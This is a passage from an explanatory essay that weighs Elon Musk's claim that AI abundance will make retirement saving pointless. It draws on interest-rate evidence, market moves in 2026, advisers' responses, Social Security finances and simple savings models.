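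At an annual return of 11 percent, $1,000 would grow to about $22,900 in thirty years, compared with $2,400 at 3 percent. But someone whose spending grew 10 percent a year would by then be spending 17 times as much, so each of those dollars would matter much less to them. After allowing for impatience, they would gain about as much from spending the $1,000 today, because the high return only compensates them for waiting until they are rich. Someone whose wages stayed flat would earn the same return without having become rich, so they would gain far more from saving.

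### What investors seem to expect

Growth should raise interest rates, so long-term rates are a clue to what investors expect from AI. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) defines transformative AI as AI that makes the world economy grow more than 30 percent a year. If investors expected that growth, real rates would be about 31 percent under the Ramsey rule.

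Interest rates would also be high if investors expected AI to kill everyone, because people have less reason to save for a future they don't expect to see. A 50 percent chance of extinction within ten years, which is lower than Nate Soares's estimate, is a risk of about 7 percent a year and would add roughly 7 percentage points to the rate lenders demand.

Chow and colleagues compared yields on inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada with growth over the following 10, 15 and 20 years, and found that higher yields tended to come before faster growth. They also used professional forecasts from 89 countries. When forecasters expected long-term growth to be one percentage point higher, real interest rates were 0.2 to 1 point higher, and about half a point higher on average.

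The evidence supports the direction of the rule better than its size. Changes in growth forecasts explained at most a tenth of the changes in rates. The four-country comparison also reuses many of the same years, and a planned test using patent announcements was unfinished in the 2023 paper.

When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first published the argument online in January 2023, real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within those 30 to 50 years or investors were badly underestimating it.

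Rates have risen a lot since then. The ten-year real yield rose from about −1.1 percent in mid-2021 to 1.9 percent in April 2026 (State Street) and 2.95 percent by 6 December (Lange 2026, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*). The thirty-year yield was around 3 percent in August, close to its highest in 18 years (Robertson 2026, *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*).

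With γ at 1, a real rate of 3 percent corresponds to growth of 2 percent a year, the usual American rate. With γ at 0.5, closer to the average that Chow and colleagues found, the same real rate corresponds to growth of 4 percent. For output to rise tenfold by 2046, it would have to grow about 12 percent a year, which corresponds to a real rate of 13 percent if γ is 1 or 7 percent if γ is 0.5. Investors clearly don't expect growth that fast.

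Investors seem even less convinced that money will stop mattering in 2036. An inflation-linked bond that pays $3 a year and returns $100 in 2056 costs about $100. Someone who was certain of Musk's date would count only the first ten payments, which are worth about $26 today. They might still buy the bond to sell to someone less convinced, but they would have no reason to keep it.

A smaller boom, or a modest chance of a large one, might not be visible in yields. Halperin said in March that growth of 10 or 30 percent would certainly show up in interest rates, but that 5 percent would be hard to detect. Under the Ramsey rule, a one in ten chance of growing 10 percent a year for a decade would add only about half a percentage point to the ten-year yield, and wars and budget deficits can easily move it by that much.

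### Why yields rose in 2026

Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, found that most of the rise in ten-year rates since February was in real rates rather than expected inflation. Real rates would rise if investors had begun to expect faster growth from AI, but there are other explanations. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) points to jumps in real yields after President Trump's tariff announcement and after the start of the war with Iran. EconoTimes' *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (2026) reports that three models attribute much of the increase to investors expecting higher short-term rates, though those expectations could reflect either growth or a central bank fighting inflation.

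Strategists at the Dutch bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly because of expected growth, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). A fifth of the one-point rise in the real yield since April is 0.2 points. With γ at 1, that would mean investors had raised their forecasts of annual growth by only 0.2 points.

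The economist Robin Brooks doubts that AI contributed even that much. In *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?* (2026), he argues from data on saving and investment that the government's deficit is the main cause. In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (2026), he reports that when AI shares fell sharply in November, the rate investors demand for the ten years starting in 2036 did not drop. He sees this as further support, because if hopes for AI had pushed yields up, the fall in shares should have brought them down.

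One week is a short test, and yields moved in the opposite direction in an earlier episode. Ten-year yields fell to 5.10 percent on 15 October during an alarm about AI, even though two new inflation reports should have raised them (Yardeni, 2026, *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*). AI has probably raised yields somewhat, but by far less than Musk's forecast would require.

### Whether low yields could be misleading

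Investors may be wrong. Someone who thinks so can borrow bonds, sell them and buy them back at a lower price if yields rise. If real yields rose from 3 to 11 percent, a ten-year inflation-linked bond would lose almost half its price, so the profit could be large. But if yields fell first, the lender of the bonds might demand more collateral than the investor could provide. Ordinary people who expect to be rich in 2040 cannot borrow cheaply against that income, and many pension funds have to hold long-term bonds whatever their managers believe.

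These obstacles weaken the signal but probably don't destroy it. An investor who bets on higher yields doesn't have to wait for abundance, because the bet pays off as soon as other investors change their minds. Halperin notes that believers in San Francisco are already moving tens of billions of dollars based on their forecasts. They have put most of the money into AI companies, where they expect to earn more.

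Uncertainty can also keep rates low. People who might become very rich or might lose their jobs save in case of the second, and their saving makes loans cheaper. Chow and colleagues include this in a fuller version of the rule:

r = ρ + γg − ½γ²v

where v is the variance of growth. If growth could easily turn out 10 points higher or lower than expected (a standard deviation of 10 points), the last term takes half a point off the rate when γ is 1 and two points when it is 2.

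The effect could be much larger if the people who buy safe bonds do not expect to share in the growth. Caleb Maresca of New York University built a model in which growth rises from 2 to 11 percent but the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero, so cautious savers would earn almost nothing. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces his summary, in which shares go from returning 6 percentage points more than safe bonds to over 20 points more. The likely reason is that AI enriches people who own risky assets, while workers who fear for their wages put their savings in safe ones.

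Low yields are therefore weak evidence against owner-only abundance. They are better evidence against the shared abundance that Musk's argument against saving depends on, because bond buyers would then expect to be rich like everyone else.

Nicholas Decker's objection in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) applies even if abundance is shared. He argues that growth brings better goods as well as more of them. If a dollar in 2046 could buy a treatment that adds ten healthy years of life, people might want to save more for 2046 even if they expected to be rich, and interest rates would fall. That possibility makes yields a less reliable guide to growth, but it also gives people a reason to save.

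Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, found that long-term yields fell around major AI model releases. They studied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released major models. Average yields on some government bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points around these dates and stayed lower for about six weeks. The drop was concentrated around 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. Around the other 13, it was too small to distinguish from chance.

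The pattern held up when compared with thousands of sets of random dates and with dates of other economic news, though removing certain pairs or trios of releases made it statistically insignificant. Andrews and Farboodi cannot tell what caused it. Investors may have expected less growth, or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction or the end of scarcity. They may also have expected that the gains would go to rich people who save most of them, or that AI would make the government's debt safer. A rise or fall in yields is therefore not a reliable sign of whether investors expect abundance.

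### Land and homes

Higher interest rates would hold down the price of anything that pays its owner over many years. If income from an asset grows steadily,

price = next year's income ÷ (return investors require − growth in that income)

A plot of land that brings in $10,000 a year is worth about $333,000 if its rent grows 2 percent a year and investors want a 5 percent return. If rents begin to grow 10 percent a year but investors now want 13 percent, the plot is still worth about $333,000, although the owner collects more rent every year. If rents grow only 5 percent while investors want 13 percent, it is worth $125,000. Chow and colleagues think land prices could soar if AI can replace workers but not land, but they add that interest rates make the outcome hard to predict.

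A retired couple who own their home can mostly ignore the home's price unless they need to sell. Someone with a fixed-rate mortgage is affected more by inflation. If they still owe $200,000 after ten years, that debt will be worth $93,000 in today's money if prices have risen 8 percent a year, or $334,000 if prices have fallen 5 percent a year.

### Why shareholders might gain little

The same formula applies to shares if their dividends grow as fast as the economy. Suppose investors want a return 4 percentage points above the Ramsey rate because shares are risky. At 2 percent growth and with γ at 1, they want a 7 percent return, and a share about to pay a $5 dividend costs $100. At 10 percent growth they want 15 percent, and the share still costs $100. With γ at 2, the same rise in growth would cut the price from $71 to $33. With γ below 1, the price would rise. Economists disagree about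 γ, and Chow and colleagues cite an estimate of 10 from mortgage data. Even if the price fell at first, people who bought afterwards would earn high returns as dividends grew.

Dividends may not grow that fast, however. If five companies sell equally good robots, competition will push the price of a robot towards what it costs to make, and customers will get most of the benefit. Chow and colleagues suggest imagining an investor who bought shares in car companies at the start of the twentieth century. Most early carmakers failed, even though cars changed the world.

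The winners may also be companies that do not exist yet or that ordinary savers cannot buy into. Governments could tax the profits heavily to pay for a universal high income, or seize a company if its AI became powerful enough. If a government shares the new wealth more generously, shareholders may keep less of it, so shares are worth most to savers who would otherwise get none.

Investors may also have paid for the growth in advance. Suppose a company earns $1 a share today and $10 in ten years, when its shares sell for 15 times earnings, or $150. Someone who paid $50 a share triples their money, but someone who paid $150 gains nothing, even though they correctly predicted the tenfold rise in profits.

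AI shares fell in autumn 2026 even though the technology was advancing quickly. OpenAI had published its 722 mathematics manuscripts on 6 October. On 5 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5 percent, ending about 12 percent below its October record (The Next Web, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...*, November 2026). The PHLX index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November (24/7 Wall St., *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...*, December 2026). At that rate, $10,000 invested in those companies at the end of September was worth about $7,500 two months later and would need to grow by a third to recover.

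Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (November 2026), attributed the November drop to worries about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction. These worries could all prove justified even if AI keeps improving, because a company with excellent AI can still pay too much for its computers or fail to get permission to build a data centre.

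Financing had been a concern since the summer. Companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, twice as much as in all of 2025, according to Robertson. Such borrowing can help push up interest rates, which makes distant profits worth less today and the next data centre more expensive. Matt King, founder of the research firm Satori Insights, predicted that real yields would keep rising until they choked off the borrowing. An AI boom can therefore lower the share prices of the companies building AI.

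The fall matters more to someone who planned to retire in December and had to sell than to someone who will hold AI shares for thirty years, for whom they may still be a good investment. Long-term government bonds would have offset little of the retiree's losses. They often rise when shares fall, but Brooks found that their yields barely moved in the first week of November. Money in a savings account would have kept its value.

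## What advisers told savers and what stopping would cost

Almost all the financial advisers and retirement economists who responded to Musk told people to keep saving. Most of them responded to the *Moonshots* podcast between January and May 2026, and some articles published after the October post reused their comments.

Business Insider asked seven experts for their views in January. "Most Americans should absolutely ignore these comments," said one of them, Geoffrey Sanzenbacher of Boston College's Center for Retirement Research, according to Briefly's *Elon Musk said retirement savings 'won't matter' in 20 years*. Alicia Munnell, who founded the centre, was also among the seven. On 2 November, IBTimes UK cited seven experts, apparently the same ones, against Musk's October claim. *Retraite : Elon Musk dit d’arrêter d’épargner* (Noude, 2026), published in Benin the same day, quoted three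 American advisers but made clear that they had spoken to Yahoo Finance in May.

Varghese (2026), Gulf News's personal finance editor, gave one of the few new answers on 29 November in *If AI makes us richer, can you afford to save less?*. The older answers are still relevant because Musk's claim has changed little. But the advisers gave them before the autumn's AI breakthroughs, and none seems to have revisited the question.

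### Doubts about the forecast

Ted Jenkin, a financial adviser, wrote in a Fox News column that Musk's advice works only if the technology arrives on schedule, the wealth spreads widely and governments adapt smoothly. Olivia Mitchell, an economist at the Wharton School, called the advice risky and potentially damaging, according to the Pension Research Council's *Why Optimism Isn't a Retirement Strategy* (2026). Sanzenbacher doubted Musk's dates in particular.

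These people are experts on retirement, not AI, so their doubts add little to the evidence about when abundance might arrive. Some of their reasons are also weak. Conor Kelly, an adviser and self-described Musk fan, pointed out that people have always had some form of money, from shells and beads to digital payments. He finds it hard to imagine money disappearing soon, according to his firm, Prime Capital Financial. That is a fair reply to the claim that money will vanish, but it doesn't address the more plausible claim that money will survive but matter less.

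Schrager answered more carefully, asking whether people would need savings in several possible futures. If AI resembles railways or electricity, growth may not speed up much. Share prices would rise, but not enough to make up for how little Americans save. If AI disappoints, shares could fall for years while the government collects less tax.

Schrager also considers a future in which AI transforms research and cures cancer. People would then live longer and need money for more years. At a real return of 4 percent, a retiree needs about $312,000 to draw $20,000 a year for 25 years, and about $373,000 to draw it for 35. Healthier people could also work longer, if there were still jobs for them. She expects carers' wages to rise in this future, so her scenario is less extreme than Musk's, in which robots do the caring and the government pays everyone well. Her argument shows that very good AI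 would not be enough to make saving pointless, but it doesn't rule out the future he predicts.

### Unshared gains and a hard transition

Several advisers accepted that AI could create enormous wealth but doubted that everyone would get some of it. Dean Anderson, founder of the New Zealand investment firm Kernel Wealth, said that trusting future governments or trillionaires to redesign taxes and welfare "is not a plan". RNZ's *Should you take Elon Musk's advice not to save for retirement?* (2026) also quotes Rupert Carlyon, founder of the pension provider Koura, who had seen no desire among the wealthy to pay higher taxes for a basic income. Shamubeel Eaqub, chief economist at the fund manager Simplicity, said there was no mechanism for making everyone equally well off.

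Eaqub's standard is higher than a saver needs, because a retired person can live well without being as rich as everyone else. New Zealand already pays a flat pension to nearly everyone aged 65 or over who has lived there long enough, regardless of what they earned or own. The government could raise that pension to share the gains from AI. Carlyon's objection is harder to answer, because somebody would have to pay for the increase.

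Varghese worried more about what could happen before any payments began. He asked readers to imagine that AI cuts their bills by Dh100 a month (about $27) while fewer shifts cut their pay by Dh400. They would have Dh300 less each month and find it harder to save, even though prices had fallen.

He made up these figures, and with the amounts reversed the same household would be Dh300 better off. The example also applies only to people still working, since a retired couple with a fixed pension would gain the Dh100. But the example shows how someone could be too poor to save during the transition even if Musk is right about prices.

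Whether pay falls may depend on how employers use the productivity gains from AI. Varghese cites a study of 5,000 customer support agents who resolved about 15 percent more issues an hour with an AI assistant. Their employer could use that gain to answer more calls, raise pay or leave vacancies unfilled. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that between 1990 and 2007 an earlier technology, industrial robots, reduced employment and wages in the American areas most exposed to them.

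Varghese also points out that people have to decide how much to save while they are still earning. By the time they learn what rent and care will cost in retirement, they may have only a few years left to make up a shortfall. This is one of the advisers' best arguments, because people who wait for better evidence about AI lose years in which they could have been saving.

### Needing the money sooner

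Savings also help people who lose a job or fall ill, as Jenkin noted. Fortune reports that 55 percent of American adults had three months of expenses in a rainy-day fund, down from 59 percent in 2021. Fewer than half could pay a $2,000 bill from savings.

Musk's October post was about the "distant future," but many people save for that and for emergencies in the same account. The investment company Vanguard runs retirement plans with 4.6 million accounts. Its *How America Saves* (2026) reports that 6 percent of workers in plans that allow hardship withdrawals made one in 2025, up from 2 percent in 2021. The median withdrawal was $1,900. Easier rules explain some of the increase, but 35 percent of those who took money out said they needed it to prevent foreclosure or eviction, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *The $110,000 Illusion* (2026). A worker who stopped paying into a 401(k) because of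 Musk's forecast could be without that emergency money long before 2036.

Savings can also increase a person's public pension by letting them claim it later. A woman who loses her job at 62 and has nothing saved may have to claim Social Security at once. According to Terzo, waiting until 70 would add $1,080 a month for life. Claiming at 62 gives her eight more years of payments, but she would have a smaller monthly payment at 85, when she may need care.

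A Boston College study cited by HousingWire, a mortgage industry news site, found that 83 percent of retirees face unexpected costs, which average about $6,000 a year. Most of the money goes to home repairs and health. Only 58 percent have enough cash to cover one year of these costs.

### Whether anyone should save less

None of these advisers recommended that any group save less now. Varghese came closest, writing that saving less could make sense if housing or care became and stayed cheaper, or if people gained a dependable new income. He thinks people should keep saving what they can until they can put a figure on either change. Pam Krueger, founder of the referral service Wealthramp, told Yahoo Finance that AI was already lowering some costs, but she refused to base her savings on that.

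Jenkin's one exception is high-interest debt, which he tells people to reduce. Someone with credit card debt at 20 percent gains more by paying it off than by investing at 5 percent. That person should usually invest less for a while, except where an employer adds to the contributions.

The advisers paid too little attention to people who have almost nothing to spare. Value Research's *How to save for Musk's utopia* argues that if Musk is right, the saver will have lost "almost nothing". That may be true for a well-paid worker. Vanguard reports a median income of $90,000 for workers who contribute to its plans and $42,000 for those who could contribute but don't. Saving $500 a month would take less than 7 percent of the higher income and about 14 percent of the lower. A family living on the lower income might have to go without dental care or a working car to save that much.

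Social Security replaces a larger share of income for low earners than for high earners, so low earners have good reason to save less than a standard plan recommends, with or without AI.

### Advisers' fees

Many of the people who criticised Musk earn more when others save. Anderson, Carlyon and Eaqub all work for companies that manage savings, and Krueger's business refers people to advisers. Value Research's writer, who runs an advisory business, tells readers to be suspicious of his enthusiasm. Someone who saves $500 a month from age 30 to 67 at a real return of 5 percent will have about $640,000, and an adviser who charges 1 percent of that balance would collect $6,400 a year.

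The advisers' financial interest is a good reason not to rely on their word, but it doesn't weaken arguments that readers can check. Sanzenbacher and Mitchell reached the same conclusion, and as academics they don't earn fees from the people they advise. The near-unanimity is weaker evidence than it looks, because journalists chose to ask people who specialise in retirement planning. Advisers also take more professional risk by telling clients to stop saving than by telling them to continue.

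People can accept the advisers' case for saving without hiring any of them. Fees matter more when they decide whom to pay. An annual charge of 1 percent would reduce the $640,000 to about $507,000, while a fund charging 0.1 percent would leave about $625,000.

### Social Security and the coming shortfall

Sanzenbacher called Musk's message "especially dangerous" because Social Security will probably have to cut benefits. Before any cut, payments will rise by 3.6 percent in January 2027, or about $75 a month on average, according to the Social Security Administration's *Social Security Announces 3.6 Percent Benefit Increase for 2027* (2026). The increase will bring the average retired worker's benefit to about $2,170.

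Many people rely on Social Security more than they expected. Terzo reports that 36 percent of workers expect it to be a major source of income, while 66 percent of retirees call it their primary source.

The fund that pays these pensions took in $1,249 billion in 2025 and spent $1,449 billion, covering the difference from reserves of about $2.3 trillion, according to the Social Security Administration's *Status of the Social Security and Medicare Programs* (2026). Its trustees, who include Bessent, expect the reserves to run out in the last quarter of 2032. After that, unless Congress acts, the fund's income would cover only 78 percent of each person's pension, falling to 62 percent by 2100.

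For the average retired worker, a 22 percent cut would mean losing about $477 a month and living on $1,693, or $1,490 after today's standard Medicare premium. To replace the lost income, the retiree would need about $143,000 in savings, withdrawing 4 percent a year.

Congress might prevent this. In 1983, it raised taxes and the retirement age shortly before the fund would have run out. It could also let the pension fund draw on the healthier disability fund, which would delay the shortfall until 2034 and reduce the cut to 17 percent. But younger workers could still lose out through higher taxes or a later retirement age.

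If AI made wages grow faster, as Schrager expects, the pension fund would collect more tax. But lower wages would hurt the fund, because taxes on wages provided 91 percent of its income in 2025. Most of the rest came from interest on reserves and taxes on benefits, so once the reserves were gone, taxes on wages would provide about 95 percent. If AI then reduced taxable wages by a tenth, the fund could pay only about 71 percent of the benefits it owed instead of 78 percent.

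### What people have saved

A few large accounts raise the average balance, which makes Americans look better prepared than they are. Vanguard's average balance at the end of 2025 was $167,970, but the median was $44,115. The Federal Reserve's 2022 household survey is broader because it counts all of a household's retirement accounts. 24/7 Wall St.'s *The Average American Has $333,940 Saved for Retirement. How Do You Compare?* (2026) lists the survey's results by age. The last column below shows what the saver who puts away $500 a month from age 30 would have in the middle of each age range.

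| Age | Median household with an account, 2022 | Saving $500 a month from 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 35 to 44 | $45,000 | $78,000 at 40 |
| 45 to 54 | $115,000 | $206,000 at 50 |
| 55 to 64 | $185,000 | $416,000 at 60 |

Balances are probably higher now because share prices have risen. But the medians leave out households without a retirement account. Only about 54 percent of households had one in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Distribution of Retirement Account Balances* (2025).

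The median household aged 55 to 64 could spend $7,400 a year from its $185,000 in savings at the 4 percent withdrawal rate. That would more than cover the 22 percent benefit cut for one average retired worker, but not for a couple who both received the average benefit. Most Americans who stopped saving would therefore do so with only a small fund.

In Vanguard plans that enrol employees automatically, 94 percent take part, compared with 64 percent in plans where employees have to sign up. Musk's advice may therefore have its largest effect on people who have not started saving, because they can follow it by doing nothing.

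### The cost of a ten-year break

A saver who starts at 30 contributes $222,000 over 37 years and has about $640,000 at 67. One who starts at 40 contributes $162,000 and has about $342,000. Skipping $60,000 of contributions in her thirties therefore costs a saver about $298,000 by 67. At the 4 percent spending rate, she has about $11,900 less to spend each year, nearly half of the average Social Security benefit.

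With monthly payments, the final sum is

F = P × [(1 + i)ⁿ − 1] ÷ i

where P is the monthly payment, i the monthly return and n the number of payments. For the first saver, P is $500, i is 0.05 ÷ 12 and n is 444. For the second, n is 324.

A return of 5 percent is reasonable for a portfolio of mostly shares, but not guaranteed. At 3 percent, close to what inflation-linked government bonds paid in December 2026, the first saver would have about $406,000 and the second $249,000. The ten-year delay would then cost about $157,000.

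A later break costs less but leaves less time to make up the loss. In this table, the person saves $500 a month from age 30 to 67, except during a ten-year break, and then tries to reach the original $640,000.

| Break | Shortfall at 67 if they resume at $500 | Monthly saving needed afterwards to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| 30 to 40 | $299,000 | $937 |
| 40 to 50 | $181,000 | $1,066 |
| 50 to 60 | $110,000 | $1,597 |

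Jenkin warned that a 40-year-old who stopped saving for ten years could easily miss out on hundreds of thousands of dollars. At a 5 percent real return, that is true only for someone who would have saved more than about $550 a month. Many people would lose less, but a loss of $181,000 is close to what the median household aged 55 to 64 with an account had in it.

The first row applies to a woman who is 30 in 2026 and waits until 2036 to see whether money still matters. If it does, she has to save almost twice as much for the next 27 years. She may manage that if her pay rises, and many people save more as they get older. But if AI holds down wages, she may need to catch up when she can least afford it.

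If she waits until 50, she needs to save $1,998 a month. That is about $24,000 a year, more than the ordinary $23,500 limit on a worker's own 401(k) contributions in 2025. People aged 50 and over may contribute more, but Vanguard reports that only 17 percent of those with the option do so.

People may have saved less because of a forecast before. At the end of 1983, 52 percent of Americans told Gallup that a world war within ten years was at least as likely as not. In *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, Bruce Russett and Joel Slemrod used telephone surveys from 1990 and found that people who feared nuclear war more were less likely to save. The surveys cannot prove that fear was the cause, and the fear may have been justified even though the war never came. But a 30-year-old who stopped saving in 1983 would still have needed a pension at 67, in 2020.

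### Employer matching and tax relief

The example leaves out employer contributions, which Vanguard reports are part of 96 percent of its plans. Workers put in 7.6 percent of their pay on average, and employers raise the total to 12.1 percent.

If an employer adds 50 cents for each dollar, the $500 a month becomes $750. The person who starts at 30 then has about $960,000 at 67, compared with $512,000 for the person who starts at 40, so the delay costs $448,000. The employer would probably match only the first $500 or so a month, so the person who starts at 40 would have to contribute about $1,156 a month to catch up.

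Workers also pay no income tax on traditional 401(k) contributions until they withdraw the money. For someone in the 22 percent federal tax bracket, a $500 contribution therefore reduces take-home pay by $390.

The size of the benefit depends on the tax rate in retirement. If the retiree still pays 22 percent, the $640,000 becomes about $499,000 after tax. Investing $390 of taxed pay every month would produce the same amount if the growth were untaxed. An ordinary investment account is taxed on dividends and gains, so the 401(k) still leaves the saver with more. If the retiree pays only 12 percent, the 401(k) leaves about $563,000, or $64,000 more than at 22 percent.

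An employer match can make saving worthwhile even for someone who expects to withdraw the money early. Suppose a worker in the 22 percent tax bracket contributes $1,000 and the employer adds $500. If the worker later leaves the job and withdraws everything before age 59½, $1,020 remains after income tax and a 10 percent penalty, even if the investments have earned nothing. If the worker had taken the $1,000 as pay, $780 would have remained after tax.

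An employer's match helps only workers who get to keep it, and some plans take it back from people who leave early. For workers who would keep the match, believing Musk's forecast is a poor reason to turn it down.

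## Deciding how much to save when the outcome is uncertain

The last of the four conditions for saving to be pointless is certainty that abundance will come. Someone who expects abundance but cannot rule out an ordinary old age has to decide how much to save before knowing which will happen. A simple model can show how sure of abundance that person must be for saving nothing to be the best choice.

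### A model with two periods

A woman earns 100 while she works and will receive a pension of 20 when she retires. Whatever she saves doubles in between, after inflation, which takes about eighteen years at a real return of 4 percent. She cares about spending in old age as much as spending now. She gives probability p to shared abundance, in which she will live so well that her savings add nothing. Otherwise the world goes on much as it does today. If she saves an amount s, then

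spending now = 100 − s

spending later, without abundance = 20 + 2s

value of the plan = u(100 − s) + (1 − p) × u(20 + 2s)

The first line is what remains of her pay. The second is her pension plus her doubled savings. In the third, u stands for utility, or how much good a given level of spending does her. She multiplies the later utility by 1 − p, the chance that her savings will matter. The sum omits her life under shared abundance because her savings would not change it.

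If utility is the logarithm of spending, an extra unit is worth 1 divided by what she spends, the textbook version used earlier. Saving one more unit then costs her 1 ÷ (100 − s) now. It gives her two units later, worth (1 − p) × 2 ÷ (20 + 2s). She should save more until these are equal, which happens when

s = (90 − 100p) ÷ (2 − p)

If she is sure that abundance won't come, she does best to save 45, so she spends 55 now and has 110 later. If the chance of abundance is 50 percent, she does best to save about 27. The best amount to save falls to zero only when that chance reaches 90 percent.

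Many people fear poverty more than logarithmic utility implies. A higher γ captures this. It is the γ of the Ramsey rule, which economists also call the coefficient of relative risk aversion, and it is 1 in the logarithmic case. If γ is 3, someone who spends twice as much gets only an eighth as much from an extra dollar. The best amount is then

s = (100k − 20) ÷ (2 + k), where k = (2 × (1 − p))^(1 ÷ 3)

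| Chance of shared abundance | Best saving, γ = 1 | Best saving, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45 | 32.5 |
| 25% | 37 | 30 |
| 50% | 27 | 27 |
| 75% | 12 | 21 |
| 90% | 0 | 15 |
| 99% | 0 | 3 |

The more cautious woman saves less than the other when both are sure abundance won't come. She already has enough for later, and the chance to double her money tempts her less. But she hardly cuts her saving as abundance becomes more likely, because she dreads living on 20. She stops saving altogether only when she is more than 99.6 percent sure abundance will come.

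If the chance of abundance is 50 percent, the two women save the same amount, because the doubling exactly offsets the chance that the savings go to waste. Each spends about 73 now and, if abundance doesn't arrive, about 73 later.

The probability in the model is the chance that the conditions on timing, share and prices all hold. The person in the earlier example who was 73 percent sure of all three would still save about 13 if γ is 1, or 22 if γ is 3.

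### If only owners gain

So far the woman faces either shared abundance or ordinary life. Suppose she splits the 50 percent chance of abundance equally, with 25 percent for shared abundance and 25 percent for owner-only abundance. In the owner-only future she has neither a wage nor a pension, but her savings grow tenfold. The value of her plan becomes

u(100 − s) + 0.5 × u(20 + 2s) + 0.25 × u(10s)

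With logarithmic utility, the best amount for her to save rises from about 27 to about 39. That is almost as much as someone who doesn't expect abundance at all would save, though she is as confident of abundance as before.

She saves more because she would have nothing else to live on in the owner-only future, not because her savings would grow tenfold. If they only doubled, the answer would still be 39, because with logarithmic utility a higher return makes her savings go further and makes her need them less in the same proportion.

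With γ at 3, the split hardly matters if savings grow tenfold. It is still best for her to save about 27, since that would already give her 270 to spend. If savings only double, the best amount rises to about 33. So the fear that abundance will reach only owners is a strong reason to own something, but a weaker reason to own a lot if the return would be very high.

Caleb Maresca, whose model of safe interest rates appeared earlier, has also studied what happens if everyone reasons this way. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), households expect to receive AI workers in proportion to their wealth, so each has a reason to save more now to get ahead of the others. Since they all save more, none of them gets ahead. Anyone who didn't save more would presumably fall behind, though that need not matter to someone who only wants a decent old age.

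### What the model leaves out

The figure of 45 is not a realistic savings rate, because the model makes retirement as long as working life. Most people work for about twice as long as they are retired, and many have a better pension than the woman in the model. If she works for 40 years at 100 a year, retires for 20 years on a pension of 40 a year, and still doubles her savings, the best amounts to save each year are closer to familiar savings rates.

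| Chance of shared abundance | Yearly saving, γ = 1 | Yearly saving, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27 | 16 |
| 50% | 12 | 12 |
| 90% | 0 | 4 |
| Saving stops at | 80% | 97% |

A bigger pension lowers the point at which she can stop, because she has less to fear from being wrong.

The model also assumes a fixed return on savings. If savings quadrupled instead of doubling, the woman in the first version would save 30 at even odds with γ at 1, and would stop saving at 95 percent rather than 90. Real savers don't know what their savings will earn, and cautious people usually save more when returns are uncertain.

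If land in popular places stays scarce, savings might be worth something even in shared abundance, so the model slightly understates how useful saving is. It also leaves out taxes, employer contributions, children, and the chance of losing a job before retirement. Its largest omission is her ability to revise her choice later.

### Why the two mistakes are unequal

Suppose the woman in the first model has to choose between saving 45 and saving nothing. If she saves and abundance comes, she will have lived on 55 instead of 100 before becoming rich. If she doesn't save and abundance doesn't come, she will live on 20 in old age instead of 110.

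With logarithmic utility, failing to save lowers her utility almost twice as much as saving needlessly, so she should save unless she is at least 65 percent sure of abundance. With γ at 3, where the full amount is 32.5, failing to save lowers her utility about 19 times as much, and the threshold rises to 95 percent.

Being able to revise the plan makes the difference larger. A woman who saves $500 a month from the age of 30 has about $78,000 at 40, at the 5 percent real return used earlier. If it is clear by then that shared abundance will arrive in five years, she can stop saving and spend about $1,470 a month before tax, on top of her pay, until it arrives. If she has saved nothing by 40 and it becomes clear that abundance isn't coming, she has to save more each month for the next 27 years to catch up.

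She may not get those 27 years, and a plan to save hard at 60 depends on her still having a job then. Beren (2026), in *57% Say They Haven't Saved Enough, and the Data Confirms It*, cites a study by the insurer Allianz that found 42 percent of retirees had stopped work earlier than they expected, mostly because of poor health or losing a job.

The asymmetry has limits. She could spend the $78,000 at 40 only if she had some warning, and if abundance arrived within months, she would have saved for nothing. Some spending also can't be postponed. A parent who skips a holiday with a six-year-old can't take it when the child is sixteen, however rich everyone has become.

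But expecting abundance is a poor reason to rush into spending. In *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, Annapurna (2026) wondered whether readers were ticking off their "bucket list" before superintelligence arrives. Another user, StanislavKrym, replied that this makes sense only if superintelligence would take away one of those opportunities. For example, if robots will soon make travel cheap and cure bad knees, someone who wants to visit Patagonia can go later.

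### Good reasons to save somewhat less

People who have good reason to expect a higher income later should save less now, whether or not that income comes from AI. In the first model with γ at 1, if the woman's pension were 60 instead of 20, she would do best to save 35 with no chance of abundance and 13 at even odds. A teacher with a secure government pension and a small mortgage is in roughly this position, and so is a trainee doctor whose pay is about to triple, although the doctor should still save later.

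Expecting a rise because AI will make the whole country richer is riskier. The country's income could grow while the doctor's own pay falls.

Declining health is another reason to save less. A dollar may do someone more good at 50 than at 85 if by 85 they can no longer travel or enjoy a restaurant. Amy Finkelstein, Erzo Luttmer and Matthew Notowidigdo estimated in 2013 that a typical increase in an older person's number of chronic diseases reduces the value of extra spending by 10 to 25 percent. If a dollar in old age were worth a fifth less to the woman, she would save 39 instead of 45, the same as if she gave shared abundance a 20 percent chance.

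Illness also brings medical bills, so this argument is weakest for people who would have to pay for their own care. Better medicine could reverse it by letting people enjoy their money at 85.

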